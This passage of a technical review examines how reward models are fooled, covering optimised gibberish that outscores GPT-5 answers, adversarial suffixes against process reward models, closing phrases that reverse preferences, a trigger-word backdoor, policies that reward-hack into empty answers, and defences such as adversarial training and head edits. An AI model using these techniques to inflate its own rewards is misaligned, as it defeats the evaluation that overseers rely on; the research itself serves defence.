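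A free-form version avoids the problem by listing the options in a sentence without letters, so the response stays identical when the list changes. DeBERTa strongly favoured the last option, with a gap of 37.2 points over the first on mathematics. The other four favoured the first option over the last, by up to 24.3 points.

A simple account of last-token pooling would predict the opposite. DeBERTa is the only BERT-style model of the five. The other four, which normally compute the score from the last token, tended to favour the option furthest from it. But the options are in the prompt, so the test doesn't measure how strongly the end of a response affects the score.

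Fein and colleagues then tried to remove the bias from the hidden state. They collected last-token hidden states for two groups of examples, one with the correct option first and one with it last, and took the difference between the two averages. Scaled to length 1, this difference is a direction p. They subtracted from each hidden state its component along p:

h′ = h − (p · h) p

With a linear head, the new score is w · h − (p · h)(w · p), so the correction removes exactly the part of the score that depends on p. If a hidden state has a component of 4 along p, and the head's weight along p is 0.5, the score falls by 2 points. (For multiple-choice questions they removed several directions, one for each position.)

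The correction reduced some gaps much more than others. DeBERTa's gap on free-form mathematics shrank from 37.2 to 8.7 points, but its general-knowledge gap shrank only from 19.1 to 18.2. For Skywork's Llama-based model, the mathematics gap shrank from 24.3 to 19.1. A few small gaps grew. Average accuracy on RewardBench2, a newer version of the benchmark, fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%, so the correction did little harm elsewhere.

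In the same study, Fein and colleagues tested hedging by replacing "The answer is …" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is …" in the correct response. The share of pairs in which the correct answer scored higher than a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6 points, and by 23 to 31 points in the four newer models. Removing a single direction from the last-token hidden state brought the drop in those four models to within 2 points of zero.

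The hedge comes at the start of the response, so opening words can change a last-token score a lot, and their effect on the final hidden state is simple enough to subtract. These responses were short, and nobody tested the same hedge at the end. Fein and colleagues did add a closing label that gave the confidence as low, medium or high. They report how well the preferred label matched correctness (a correlation of 0.35 at best), but not how much the label changed the score.

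### Scoring every one-token response

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, tested the shortest possible responses, which are single tokens. They used ten reward models to score every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" There were about 128,000 tokens for the models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma.

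A single token can change the score greatly. In a 2-billion-parameter model based on Gemma 2, "LOVE" ranked highest at 4.56 and a term for sexual violence ranked lowest at −9.63. The average over the tokens shared by all ten models was −5.28, with a standard deviation of 1.4, so "LOVE" scored about seven standard deviations above average. In all ten models, most tokens scored poorly and a few scored far better, giving the distribution a longer tail at the top than at the bottom.

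Trivial differences in how a word was written changed its score by very different amounts. The Gemma-based model gave "love" a score of 4.34 or 4.31 depending on whether the token included a leading space. In a Llama-based model from the same developer, writing "love" in capitals raised its score from 2.28 to 3.25.

The scores also depended on the wording of the question and on how common a word is. When Christian and colleagues asked for the worst thing ever, negative words scored higher, as they should. More common words also tended to score higher. After controlling for how positive or negative each word is, this effect remained significant in two of the ten models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". The researchers suspect this effect comes from the underlying language model, which learned to give common words high probability.

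The experiment gives little evidence that putting the highest-scoring tokens at the end of a bad response would raise its score. A one-token response is the whole answer as well as its last token, so most of the range in scores reflects a difference in content. For example, "LOVE" is a good reply to the question and a fragment of computer code isn't. In a long response, the hidden state at the last token also draws on hundreds of earlier tokens, so the final word may have little influence.

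The experiment also could not distinguish between pooling rules. When a response has one token, the average over its hidden states is (1/1) h_1 = h_1. Last-token, max and attention pooling over the response also give h_1, so the head receives the same vector under all four rules. The rules can differ only when the response has at least two tokens. To learn how endings affect the score, a researcher would have to append each token to a long response and also insert it near the beginning. Christian and colleagues extended their work to longer strings, but they used a gradient search that builds the whole response.

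The models also differed in what they scored as valuable. On a list of about 7,500 people, things and concepts, the rank correlation between pairs of models averaged 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement. A word that one reward model overrates may therefore not raise the score from another.

### Punctuation, paragraph breaks and missing endings

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) gives figures for exclamation marks and paragraph breaks, though they come from sorting existing RewardBench pairs by whether the better response had more or fewer of each feature than the worse one. The paper includes a 70-billion-parameter model for comparison.

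| Reward model | More exclamation marks | Fewer | More paragraph breaks | Fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM (2B) | 94.3 | 85.6 | 92.8 | 90.7 |
| FsfairX (7B) | 90.8 | 71.1 | 93.2 | 75.6 |
| INF (70B) | 97.9 | 90.7 | 97.8 | 93.9 |

FsfairX was almost 20 points less accurate when the better response had fewer exclamation marks. But enthusiastic responses are often long, and the model also favoured length. A simple length penalty that didn't depend on punctuation raised the 71.1 accuracy to 77.3 and the 75.6 to 86.6. Length must therefore explain much of the apparent effect of paragraph breaks and some of the apparent effect of exclamation marks. Shinoda and colleagues counted the marks anywhere in the response, so the remaining effect has no particular connection with the end either.

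Edits that run through the whole response raise another difficulty, because people may also prefer the edited version. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) addressed this by measuring how far four reward models' preferences departed from people's when responses were rewritten to be more structured, vaguer or heavier in jargon. The gap was smallest for structure, at about 15%. A preference for lists is therefore a smaller error than how often the structured version wins would suggest. The same comparison would be useful for closing pleasantries, which some readers appreciate.

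*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) removed either the question, the last steps of a mathematical solution or all of the steps, and measured the absolute change in score. Removing the last steps changed the score more than removing the question did. Unlike Zang's masking test, which measured accuracy, this test could detect the effect of removing a prompt that both responses share. But the last steps usually contain the solution's conclusion, so a good reward model's score should change when they are removed. Cutting the same length of text from the middle would show how much of the change comes from losing part of the argument and how much from losing the end.

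## Optimised attacks on reward models

A fixed edit tests one idea about what a reward model might overrate, while a search can find weaknesses that nobody thought to test for. The search tries many texts, keeps the ones that score highest and often builds its next attempts on them. The resulting texts may look nothing like what a person or an ordinary policy would write.

### What a search adds

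Even blind search can be effective. Suppose the score changes from random closing phrases are normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 points. One phrase would almost never close a 1.5-point gap between two responses, but the best of 1,000 would add about 1.6 points on average. Returns then diminish quickly, and the best of 100,000 would add only about 2.2 points on average.

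Christian and colleagues scored every one-token response, which required no feedback. This approach is impractical for longer responses, because a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 16 billion responses of two tokens. Most attacks therefore use feedback. A white-box attack uses the network's weights to compute gradients, which estimate how the score would change if one token replaced another. A black-box attack has access only to scores. It can modify the best texts so far and score them again, or train a language model to write high-scoring text.

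An attack's success rate depends heavily on the amount of search. Tamber and colleagues used character and word edits to attack retrievers, models that find relevant passages for a search query. Their smaller search scored up to 8,192 versions of a passage and their larger one up to 131,072. The larger search raised the success rate from 72% to almost 100% against an ordinary retriever, and from 9% to 78% against one they had trained to resist such edits. A low success rate may therefore mean only that the search stopped early. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) attacked language models that had classification heads and found that success rose smoothly with the computing power used for the attack.

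### Gibberish that outscores good answers

The most extreme scores come from an attack called TOMPA, described in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026). It starts with an ordinary language model that answers prompts. A fixed mapping replaces each token the model writes with a different one, which turns a sensible answer into nonsense before the reward model reads it. The attack then trains this model on the reward model's scores using GRPO, which compares eight answers to the same prompt and makes the above-average ones more likely. The training omits the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. One pass through the 10,000 training prompts requires 80,000 scored answers. The attack doesn't need the reward model's weights.

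They tried two codes. One reads the attacking model's token numbers with the vocabulary of a different model family, and the other applies a fixed random shuffle to a single vocabulary. Their main target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2, and they repeated the attack on a related model built on Qwen3-8B. The table gives results for eight responses to each of 100 new prompts. A response succeeds if it outscores an answer to the same prompt by OpenAI's GPT-5.

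| Text | Llama-based model: mean score | Success | Qwen-based model: mean score | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers | 17.48 | – | 8.12 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| Attack using another vocabulary | 33.64 | 97.6% | 16.86 | 97.9% |
| Attack using a shuffled vocabulary | 43.78 | 100% | 14.81 | 92.9% |

The two reward models use different scales, so the scores are comparable only within a column. In both, the trained gibberish scored well above competent answers, and random gibberish scored far below them. The shuffled vocabulary alone doesn't explain the result, because text from it averaged −18.15 on the Llama-based model before training and succeeded about 1% of the time.

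The way Zhang and colleagues converted token IDs may have helped the attack that used another vocabulary. Qwen's vocabulary is larger than Llama's, so they replaced every ID beyond the end of Llama's list with the last entry, a reserved marker that ordinary text doesn't contain. The marker recurs throughout the printed example of this attack. A tokenizer that treats typed markers as ordinary characters would block it, but would probably not stop the shuffled-vocabulary attack, which left special tokens unshuffled and still scored higher. The printed example of the shuffled-vocabulary attack consists mostly of repeated programming terms and scraps of several languages.

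TOMPA is a poor test of suffixes because the whole response is gibberish, so there is no real answer to dilute its score under mean pooling. If every token scored 30, the response would score 30 too. The attacker also probably didn't control the token that the reward head scored, because both reward models receive responses in a chat template, which normally puts the same closing marker after each one. In that case, the gibberish affected the score through attention.

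### The jump in the truncation test

For the Llama-based model and the attack that used another vocabulary, Zhang and colleagues also truncated the gibberish at 256-token intervals and scored each piece. The shortest pieces had negative mean scores. Longer ones fluctuated at modest positive values, and every piece of up to 1,792 tokens scored below the GPT-5 average. Between 1,792 and 2,048 tokens, the mean score jumped from about 7 to above 30.

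A last-position effect could produce this jump. If the final 256 tokens contain a pattern that strongly affects the closing position, the score stays low until they appear. A mean-pooled model with a linear head could hardly behave this way. To lift an average from 7 to 30, the last 256 tokens would need an average token score of

(30 × 2,048 − 7 × 1,792) / 256 = 191

Under last-token pooling, only one hidden state has to change.

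Length could also explain the extreme score. The responses repeat the same fragments many times, and the reward model may react strongly only when the sequence contains enough of them. Zhang and colleagues favour this explanation. It would require some kind of threshold, because the last 256 tokens barely change the proportion of gibberish in the input. After a 100-token prompt, 1,792 tokens of gibberish make up 94.7% of the input, and 2,048 tokens make up 95.3%.

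The attacking model's training may also have contributed. The model received scores only for complete responses, so training did not optimise the shorter pieces to score well, whatever the mechanism.

Cutting tokens from the end changes both the length of the text and its ending, so either could explain the drop in score. Removing 256 tokens from the beginning instead would shorten the text by the same amount but keep its ending. A score that stayed above 30 would suggest that the changed ending caused the drop, while a score of about 7 would suggest that the shorter length did. Moving the final 256 tokens to the front would test position more directly, because the length and the tokens would stay the same.

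### Suffixes against process reward models

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) optimised text to append to an answer. They attacked three process reward models, which score each step of a mathematical solution. For the two Skywork models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, they used the last step's score as the score of the whole solution. For the Qwen model, with 7 billion parameters, they used the lowest step score.

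The attack used gradients to choose up to 100 tokens that would raise the average score of eight flawed solutions to problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school competition. The same tokens were then added to eight solutions to 2025 problems, which the search had not used. The table gives mean scores by the number of added tokens.

| Model | Problems | None | 1 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
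| Skywork 1.5B | 2024 | 0.237 | 0.289 | 0.576 | 0.954 |
| Skywork 1.5B | 2025 | 0.305 | 0.335 | 0.529 | 0.924 |
| Skywork 7B | 2024 | 0.287 | 0.222 | 0.352 | 0.346 |
| Skywork 7B | 2025 | 0.320 | 0.261 | 0.389 | 0.377 |
| Qwen 7B | 2024 | 0.658 | 0.355 | 0.354 | 0.437 |
| Qwen 7B | 2025 | 0.287 | 0.309 | 0.282 | 0.245 |

A 100-token suffix made the small Skywork model score flawed solutions as almost certainly right, and it worked nearly as well on the new problems. The suffixes consisted mainly of mathematical connecting words and formatting. As with TOMPA, the attack depended on the search. At the start of the optimisation, the 100 tokens gave a mean score of 0.11, lower than the solutions scored with no suffix.

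The larger Skywork model also reads its score at the end and received its suffix in the same place, but its score never rose above 0.352 on the 2024 problems. This scoring rule alone is evidently not enough to make a model this easy to fool. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that size offers some defence. But the search found a slightly worse suffix with 100 tokens than with 50, even though more tokens should give it more options. It had probably not found the best suffix, so 0.352 is a lower limit on what an attacker could reach. Each set also has only eight solutions, so small differences mean little.

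### Why the minimum blocks a suffix

If a reward model scores a solution by its lowest step score, a suffix can lower that score but can't raise it, because causal attention prevents added text from changing the scores of earlier steps. Suppose three steps score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8, and a suffix adds a fourth step that scores 0.99. The solution's score rises from 0.8 to 0.99 if the model uses the last step's score, but stays at 0.2 if it uses the minimum.

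For this reason, Tiwari and colleagues put the added tokens before the solution when they attacked the Qwen model. Tokens there can affect every step, but they have to raise the lowest score without pushing any other step below the target. Tiwari and colleagues say that taking the minimum prevents inflation, and the arithmetic makes that plausible. The experiment can't confirm it, because the Qwen and Skywork models also differ in training, baseline scores and attack position. A better comparison would combine the step scores from one model both ways.

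A policy can get a high minimum step score by writing fewer steps. When Tiwari and colleagues trained a small language model with the Qwen model's scores as the reward, it came to produce only a sentence saying it would solve the problem. The sentence contains no error, so no step scored badly. The reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. Using the minimum therefore stops the suffix attack but still gives empty answers high scores.

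Training against the small Skywork model also failed. Rewards exceeded 0.8, but accuracy peaked at 3 to 4%. On problems from the 2025 competition, the trained policy's solutions received an average reward of 0.641, compared with 0.246 for the original policy. Rewording the trained policy's solutions without changing the mathematics lowered their average to 0.472, so Tiwari and colleagues attribute 43% of the gain to style. The rewording affected whole solutions, so this figure doesn't show how much of the gain came from the endings.

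### Reversing preferences with rewrites and closing phrases

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses gradients to decide where to edit. For each token in a pair of responses, the method measures how sensitive the score difference is to a small change in the token's embedding. It selects the five most sensitive tokens in each response and prompts GPT-4o to reword the text at those places while keeping its meaning. It repeats this up to 15 times, stopping once the reward model scores the worse response higher.

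The study also tested closing phrases without such a search. It added a warning about harm or unreliability to the better response and an endorsement to the worse one, trying up to five fixed pairs of phrases until one reversed the preference. The next table gives the share of preferences each method reversed, counting only response pairs the reward model had ranked correctly. HH is Anthropic's published set of human comparisons about harmlessness, and TruthfulQA tests common misconceptions.

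| Reward model | HH: correct at first | Reworded | Closing phrases | TruthfulQA: correct at first | Reworded | Closing phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Llama 8B | 61.9% | 41.0% | 36.0% | 28.4% | 63.1% | 85.0% |
| Skywork Qwen 4B | 63.8% | 37.8% | 33.1% | 28.4% | 64.1% | 71.9% |
| Beaver 7B | 53.0% | 53.2% | 76.0% | 14.4% | 60.0% | 99.4% |
| Poisoned 7B | 73.9% | 30.7% | 26.6% | 63.6% | 27.7% | 23.9% |

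On HH, five ready-made endings reversed nearly as many preferences as up to 15 rounds of guided rewording in three of the four models, and many more in the fourth, Beaver. This makes endings look like an easy way to change a ranking. But the study didn't test the same phrases at the start of a response, where a statement about safety might work just as well. The study also assumes that the phrases preserve meaning, which isn't clear, since a person might reasonably mark down an answer that warns readers it could be harmful.

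The TruthfulQA rates need particular caution. Three of the models initially ranked fewer than 30% of those pairs correctly, so the test covers a small and unusual selection. Many of the correct rankings may have had narrow margins, which would make them easy to reverse.

A separate test used the poisoned model, which had learned from 10% of its training examples to reverse its preferences when a trigger word appeared. Putting the word in the prompt, just before the response, reversed 92.5% of correct preferences on HH and 96.9% on TruthfulQA. The full response came between the trigger and the end of the text, so a model can learn to preserve the effect of a single word across many tokens.

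### How well the detector worked

The study's detector looks for traces of these edits inside the reward model. It passes hidden states from layer 12 through a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each vector as a combination of a few features from a large set. It averages the features over each response, takes the difference between the two averages and feeds the result to a small classifier.

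On HH, the detector distinguished successful attacks from unedited pairs with 92 to 98% accuracy. The same classifier was close to chance on reworded pairs when given the original hidden states instead of the sparse features. On TruthfulQA, the detector's accuracy was 79 to 100%.

The detector was less accurate on attacks from sources it had not seen in training. For the Llama-based Skywork model on HH, accuracy dropped from 93.9% to 83.1% with new closing phrases, and from 94.6% to 72.5% when Anthropic's Claude did the rewording instead of GPT-4o. Part of the original accuracy may therefore reflect GPT-4o's writing style. Harmless examples that included reworded pairs that failed to reverse the preference would have tested this. The detector also needs two responses to compare, which limits its use in training that scores responses one at a time.

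A related correction for single responses adds a learned, weighted sum of the averaged features to the reward model's score, in effect combining last-token pooling with mean pooling. On HH, it restored the correct order in 81% of the pairs that closing phrases had reversed in the Llama-based model, but in only 21% of the reworded pairs. In the poisoned model, it restored 92% of the pairs reversed by closing phrases when it averaged sparse features, and 75% when it averaged ordinary hidden states. The corrections had learned from examples of the same phrases, so the results don't show that averaging alone would have helped.

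### Is last-token pooling the cause?

These attacks show that the reward models are exploitable, but not that last-token pooling is the cause. TOMPA did not vary the pooling rule or the attack's position, and *Reward Under Attack* changed the model, the position and the way of combining scores all at once.

Tamber and colleagues come closer to a test of pooling because they ran the same searches on scorers that pool differently. Their retriever averages the hidden states of a BERT model. Their reward models and their reranker, which scores a query and a passage together, use a linear head on a causal language model. That head normally reads the last token. The table gives success rates for the larger search, including attacks on three Skywork-Reward-V2 models.

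| Scorer | Character and word edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Swaps suggested by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever, mean pooling | 99.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Reranker, Qwen3 0.6B | 94.2% | 97.9% | 93.8% |
| Reward model, Llama 3.2 3B | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% |
| Skywork, Llama 3.2 1B | 86.0% | 86.3% | 95.0% |
| Skywork, Llama 3.2 3B | 57.3% | 68.3% | 89.7% |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 84.0% | 88.0% | 93.7% |

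The mean-pooled retriever was at least as easy to fool as the others, so these searches don't depend on the score being read from a single position. This doesn't show that mean pooling is worse, because the retriever is also a much smaller network of a different kind, its score measures similarity to a query, and success means ranking first among millions of passages. The searches also edited existing text instead of adding a suffix.

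The two reward models built on Llama 3.2 3B are a fairer comparison because they also have the same kind of head. Character and word edits fooled one 93% of the time and the other 57%. Skywork trained its model on 26 million preference pairs, far more than Tamber and colleagues had. Training can thus greatly affect how easily a model is fooled, without any change in pooling. More parameters didn't reliably help, since the 8B Skywork model was easier to fool than the 3B one.

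When Tamber and colleagues inserted unrelated sentences into good texts, the score rose 31.2% of the time on the retriever, 21.1% on the reranker and 2.3% on their reward model. The reranker and the reward model have the same kind of head, but their rates differ by 18.8 percentage points. These insertions were spread evenly over the start, middle and end of the texts, but the published rates combine all three positions. Separate rates would have controlled for position, which most of this research does not do.

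Howe and colleagues trained spam classifiers of several sizes to resist optimised suffixes, then moved the same kind of attack elsewhere in the text. The larger models kept most of their resistance when the hostile tokens came 90% of the way through, but no model reliably resisted tokens at the start. They ran the test at the start with only one random seed, and they studied classifiers rather than reward models.

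## Retraining the model while keeping last-token pooling

If changing only the training shrinks a weakness, last-token pooling was not sufficient to produce it. Pooling may still have made the weakness easier to learn or harder to remove. Failed retraining proves little about pooling, because it may have been the wrong kind of training.

### Penalising edits that raise the score

Tamber and colleagues retrained their 3-billion-parameter Llama reward model with an extra penalty. For each training response y, they made one small edit to get ỹ and added

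c × max(0, r(x, ỹ) − r(x, y))²

to the loss, where c sets the strength. An edit that raises the score from 1.0 to 1.5 costs 0.25c, and one that lowers the score costs nothing. The penalty assumes that random damage or an irrelevant sentence never improves a response, so it needs no new human labels.

They edited the text in three ways, by changing characters and words, swapping tokens using gradients, and adding unrelated sentences. A fourth method, projected gradient descent (PGD), shifts the token embeddings slightly in the direction that most increases the training loss, then trains on both the original and shifted versions. The table gives attack success rates at medium training strength. They reran the searches against each retrained model.

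| Training | Character and word edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Swaps suggested by a language model | Inserted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| Character and word edits | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| PGD | 89.0% | 92.7% | 98.0% | 1.99% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
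| All four | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

Tamber and colleagues don't say which position the reward head reads, though it is normally the last token. The comparison between rows doesn't depend on the position, since every version has the same architecture.

Stronger training helped more. At the highest strength, training on gradient-guided swaps cut the success rates of the three search attacks to 30.3%, 42.0% and 89.7%, while average accuracy on ordinary pairs fell only from 63.3% to 62.8%. Much of the original weakness therefore came from how the model was first trained. Swaps suggested by a language model remained effective throughout, though some of these successes may not be errors by the reward model, because a fluent substitution can make a bad response better.

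Training against one attack did not always protect against others. Training on inserted sentences made the reward model somewhat more resistant to the other attacks, but it made the reranker slightly easier to fool with character and word edits. PGD at its lowest and highest strengths raised the success rate of inserted sentences against the reward model to about 4%. Training on paraphrases, which had helped in Wu and colleagues' tests, did little here.

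### Where the inserted sentences went

Sentence insertion is the only attack in the table that adds text without changing the rest. The published rates combine evenly spread insertions with others that a language model worked into the text, so they give only an upper bound on the success rate of insertions at the end. If the two methods count equally, a sixth of the insertions were plain additions at the end. If every success came from that sixth, the success rate there would be 6 × 2.33%, or 14%, before the special training and about 0.2% after it.

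A reward model can therefore learn to stop rewarding an irrelevant closing sentence, and presumably this one did so while reading its score from the last token. The result is stronger because the test sentences did not appear in training. But they were random sentences from Wikipedia and web passages, whereas an attacker would choose sentences deliberately. At a success rate of 0.03%, an attacker who tried 10,000 sentences would expect about three to raise the score, perhaps by very little. Tamber and colleagues did not search for the best closing sentence or for an optimised suffix against the retrained models.

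The same training lowered the success rate of inserted sentences from 21.1% to 0.2% on the reranker, but only from 31.2% to 10.2% on the mean-pooled retriever. Mean pooling didn't make this weakness easier to remove, though the retriever had a harder task because it reads a passage without seeing the query.

In one printed example, the search changed only the end of a harmful guide, from step 6 onwards. After 371 gradient-guided swaps, the guide outscored a refusal. There is no matching example with edits only to the opening steps, so this one doesn't show that the end was easier to attack.

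### Policies trained on the sturdier scores

Tamber and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B separately on scores from an ordinary reward model and from one retrained with all four methods. Gemini 3 Flash compared the resulting policies on about 1,800 prompts. With the weaker of two drift penalties, the policy trained on the retrained model's scores won 46.3% of comparisons and lost 42.6%. With the stronger penalty, it won 46.1% and lost 39.9%. It also drifted less from the starting model, which they interpret as a sign of reduced reward hacking.

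These gains are modest, and less drift doesn't necessarily mean less hacking. The retrained reward model was also slightly more accurate on ordinary pairs (67.8% against 66.9%), which could explain some of the benefit. But a version with stronger training had nearly the same accuracy as the ordinary model and a worse validation loss, and its policy did about as well, so robustness probably contributed. It is unclear from this comparison whether the policies' closing lines changed.

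### Searching for disagreement

Tamber and colleagues chose their training edits in advance. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a language model to find a reward model's errors without being told what to look for. Their method, Adv-RM, uses two reward models: the target R₁ and a second model R₂. Both have their scores rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The attacking model earns

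R₁(x, y) − λ R₂(x, y)

if the response scores above the target's average for ordinary responses to that prompt. Otherwise it earns a much lower reward. Bukharin and colleagues tried λ at 8, 10 and 12. With λ = 10, a response that scores 1 on the target and −2 on the second model earns 21, while one that scores 3 and 2 earns −17.

Disagreement was a good sign of poor quality only when it was extreme. In a test that used a third reward model as the standard of quality, the correlation between disagreement and quality was −0.70 for the attacking model's responses but −0.05 for ordinary ones. This is a reason to use disagreement to find training examples and not to subtract it from every reward.

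The attack worked on three large reward models. Human annotators checked 50 pairs of responses for each model and confirmed that the model had scored the worse response higher in 100% of pairs for Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model, 83% for NVIDIA's 70-billion-parameter model and 79% for NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter model. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter model to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the 340-billion-parameter model to text without punctuation. The attacks hardly transferred between models.

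None of these specifically attacks the ending, although the attacking model could write any ending. The search avoids weaknesses that both reward models share, so these results don't show that endings are safe. Suppose a closing phrase raises the score by 3 points on both models. With λ = 10, it changes the attacking model's reward by 3 − 30 = −27, so training steers the attacking model away from the phrase. If last-token pooling makes all reward models overrate similar endings, Adv-RM is badly suited to finding them.

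To repair a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 pairs to its training data, each with an ordinary response marked as chosen and an attack response marked as rejected. They trained a new model from scratch, attacked it and repeated the process. After two rounds the attack no longer worked. Policies trained on the repaired model's scores kept improving for two to three times as many steps as policies trained the usual way. The reward model's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.3% to 84.0%. The process took three times as much computing as ordinary training. Adding many more attack pairs made the policies worse, probably because the pairs resembled one another.

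Bukharin and colleagues attacked the retrained model again, a useful check that many studies of defences omit. But they used the same attack, which misses errors that the models share, and did not try optimised suffixes. Pathmanathan and Huang's *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* uses the target model's own scores, rather than disagreement between models, to steer text generation towards responses that the target scores incorrectly. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* extends adversarial training to models that check each step of a solution.

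### Hong and colleagues' penalty on the average score

Hong and colleagues changed the loss without adding any data. They wanted to reduce over-optimisation, in which a reward model keeps improving on familiar data while it stagnates or gets worse on new prompts and on responses from unfamiliar models. They trace it to the lengths, or norms, of the hidden states. A linear score can be written as

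r(x, y) = ‖w‖ × ‖h_T‖ × cos ψ

where ψ is the angle between the head's weights and the hidden state. In their models ‖w‖ stayed close to 1, so the wider score gaps that the Bradley-Terry loss favours had to come from the hidden states. The distance between the chosen and rejected hidden states did increase during training, and it varied more and more from pair to pair.

Their remedy adds the squared average of all 2n scores in a batch of n pairs:

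L = L_BT + λ × ( (1/2n) Σ r )²

The formula penalizes a batch when its average score differs from zero, although Hong and colleagues describe it as a penalty on extreme scores. A batch with scores of 100 and −100 averages zero and incurs no penalty. The formula's gradient pushes every score in a batch by the same amount. The gradient that Hong and colleagues print grows with each response's own score, so it belongs to a different penalty, the average of the squared scores.

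Hong and colleagues' penalty can keep the midpoint of each pair's scores near zero, because batches are random and a pair in which both responses score high tends to raise the average of its batch. The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't penalize an overrated closing line that both responses share, but such a line does raise the pair's midpoint, so the penalty could lead training to correct the overrating. Nobody has tested whether it does.

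The evidence that norms are the cause is mixed. Hidden-state norms varied less when the penalty was used, but the norms plotted for the model built on Llama 3.2 3B all fall between about 90.75 and 92.75, a range of roughly 2%. With ‖w‖ near 1 and the angle unchanged, a 2% change in norm would move a score of 5 by only 0.1. Most of the variation in scores must come from the direction of the hidden state, so the spread in norms looks more like a symptom than a cause. Another loss, which divides the score gap by the overall size of the two scores, should also have removed the incentive to inflate scores, but it did worse than standard training in every test.

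The practical results are more convincing than the explanation. The next table gives accuracy on RM-Bench for reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B. Hard pairs are again those where the worse response has the more elaborate style.

| Penalty strength λ | Hard pairs | Easy pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Skywork's published model) | 47.8 | 88.4 | 70.1 |
| 0.0001 | 47.9 | 87.4 | 69.9 |
| 0.001 | 52.1 | 85.0 | 70.2 |
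| 0.01 | 55.7 | 81.9 | 70.0 |

Hong and colleagues report a gain of more than 5% on complex tasks, which holds for hard pairs at the strongest setting. Accuracy on those pairs rose by 7.9 points, but it fell by 6.5 points on easy pairs and didn't change overall. The penalty made the model less swayed by style but no better at judging responses overall. The accuracy gap between easy and hard pairs shrank from 40.6 to 26.2 points. In Miao and colleagues' baselines, switching Qwen3-8B from last-token to mean pooling shrank the same gap by 15.9 points. Training can thus reduce a preference for elaborate style about as much as a new pooling rule did in that case.

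Hong and colleagues then used the model with λ = 0.001 to train a small policy based on Qwen2.5-1.5B. They tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares responses and the win rate is adjusted for length. The average response length was 1,337, compared with 2,247 before reinforcement learning and 2,180 after training with the ordinary reward model. This is the advertised 40% reduction. The advertised 7% gain in win rate is relative, since the rate rose by only 0.6 points, from 8.41% to 9.02%. The fall in length is much more convincing than this gain. A reward model that favours length less gives a policy less incentive to pad its answers. However, none of these tests added a suffix to a fixed response or searched for one.

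### Changing only the head

An even smaller change leaves every hidden state as it was. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, edit only the weight vector w of a finished reward model. For an attribute such as length, confidence or flattery, they estimate a direction C in which hidden states vary with that attribute. They then replace w with

w′ = w − λ × (w · C)/(C · C) × C

With λ = 1, this removes the part of the score that depends on C, much as Fein and colleagues did by editing the hidden state. Liu and colleagues choose λ separately for each attribute and limit how much the edit may lower accuracy on held-out preference pairs. For each new dataset, they use the responses and their scores to pick the edits that seem most relevant, without knowing which responses people preferred.

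Average accuracy across five reward models on RM-Bench's hard pairs rose from 52.5% to 60.8%, compared with 56.7% after further training with an established method for reducing bias. On a set of human comparisons in which style conflicts with preference, the accuracy of one model built on Mistral 7B rose from 20.3% to 56.1%.

The head receives the same pooled vector before and after the edit, so these gains can't come from collecting more information across the text. The vector already held enough information to rank many of these pairs correctly, but the original head used it badly. The edit may not help against hostile endings, because the attributes come from a fixed list and an optimised suffix need not resemble any of them. An attacker could also run a new search against w′.

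### Training every position to predict the final score

In Nikulkov's temporally coherent reward modelling, the score at each token should equal the expected final score given the text so far, which makes the scores before the last token meaningful. If half of the likely continuations would end with a score of 2 and half with −1, the score at that point should be 0.5.

Write s_t for the score at response token t and s_T for the final score. The loss adds two terms for each response:

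L = L_BT + 0.1 Σ (s_t − [s_{t+1}])² + 0.01 Σ (s_t − [s_T])²

The first new term pulls each score towards the next one, and the second pulls it towards the final one. These terms produce expected scores because the prediction that minimises squared error is the average outcome. Training treats the values in square brackets as fixed, so the loss moves the earlier scores towards the later ones without directly pulling the final score towards anything. The architecture and data stay the same.

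The table compares standard and coherent versions of two reward models. The last two columns are root-mean-square values, in points.

| Base model | Version | Accuracy at the end | Accuracy halfway | Change per token | Distance from final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Standard | 92.6% | 51.1% | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Coherent | 92.5% | 84.7% | 0.24 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | Standard | 93.5% | 60.1% | 1.0 | 1.4 |
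| Qwen3 32B | Coherent | 93.6% | 88.9% | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The coherent versions are far steadier with no real loss of final accuracy, although the weights need careful tuning. In a separate test with only the second term, raising its weight from 0.01 to 1 cut final accuracy from 92.7% to 72.8%.

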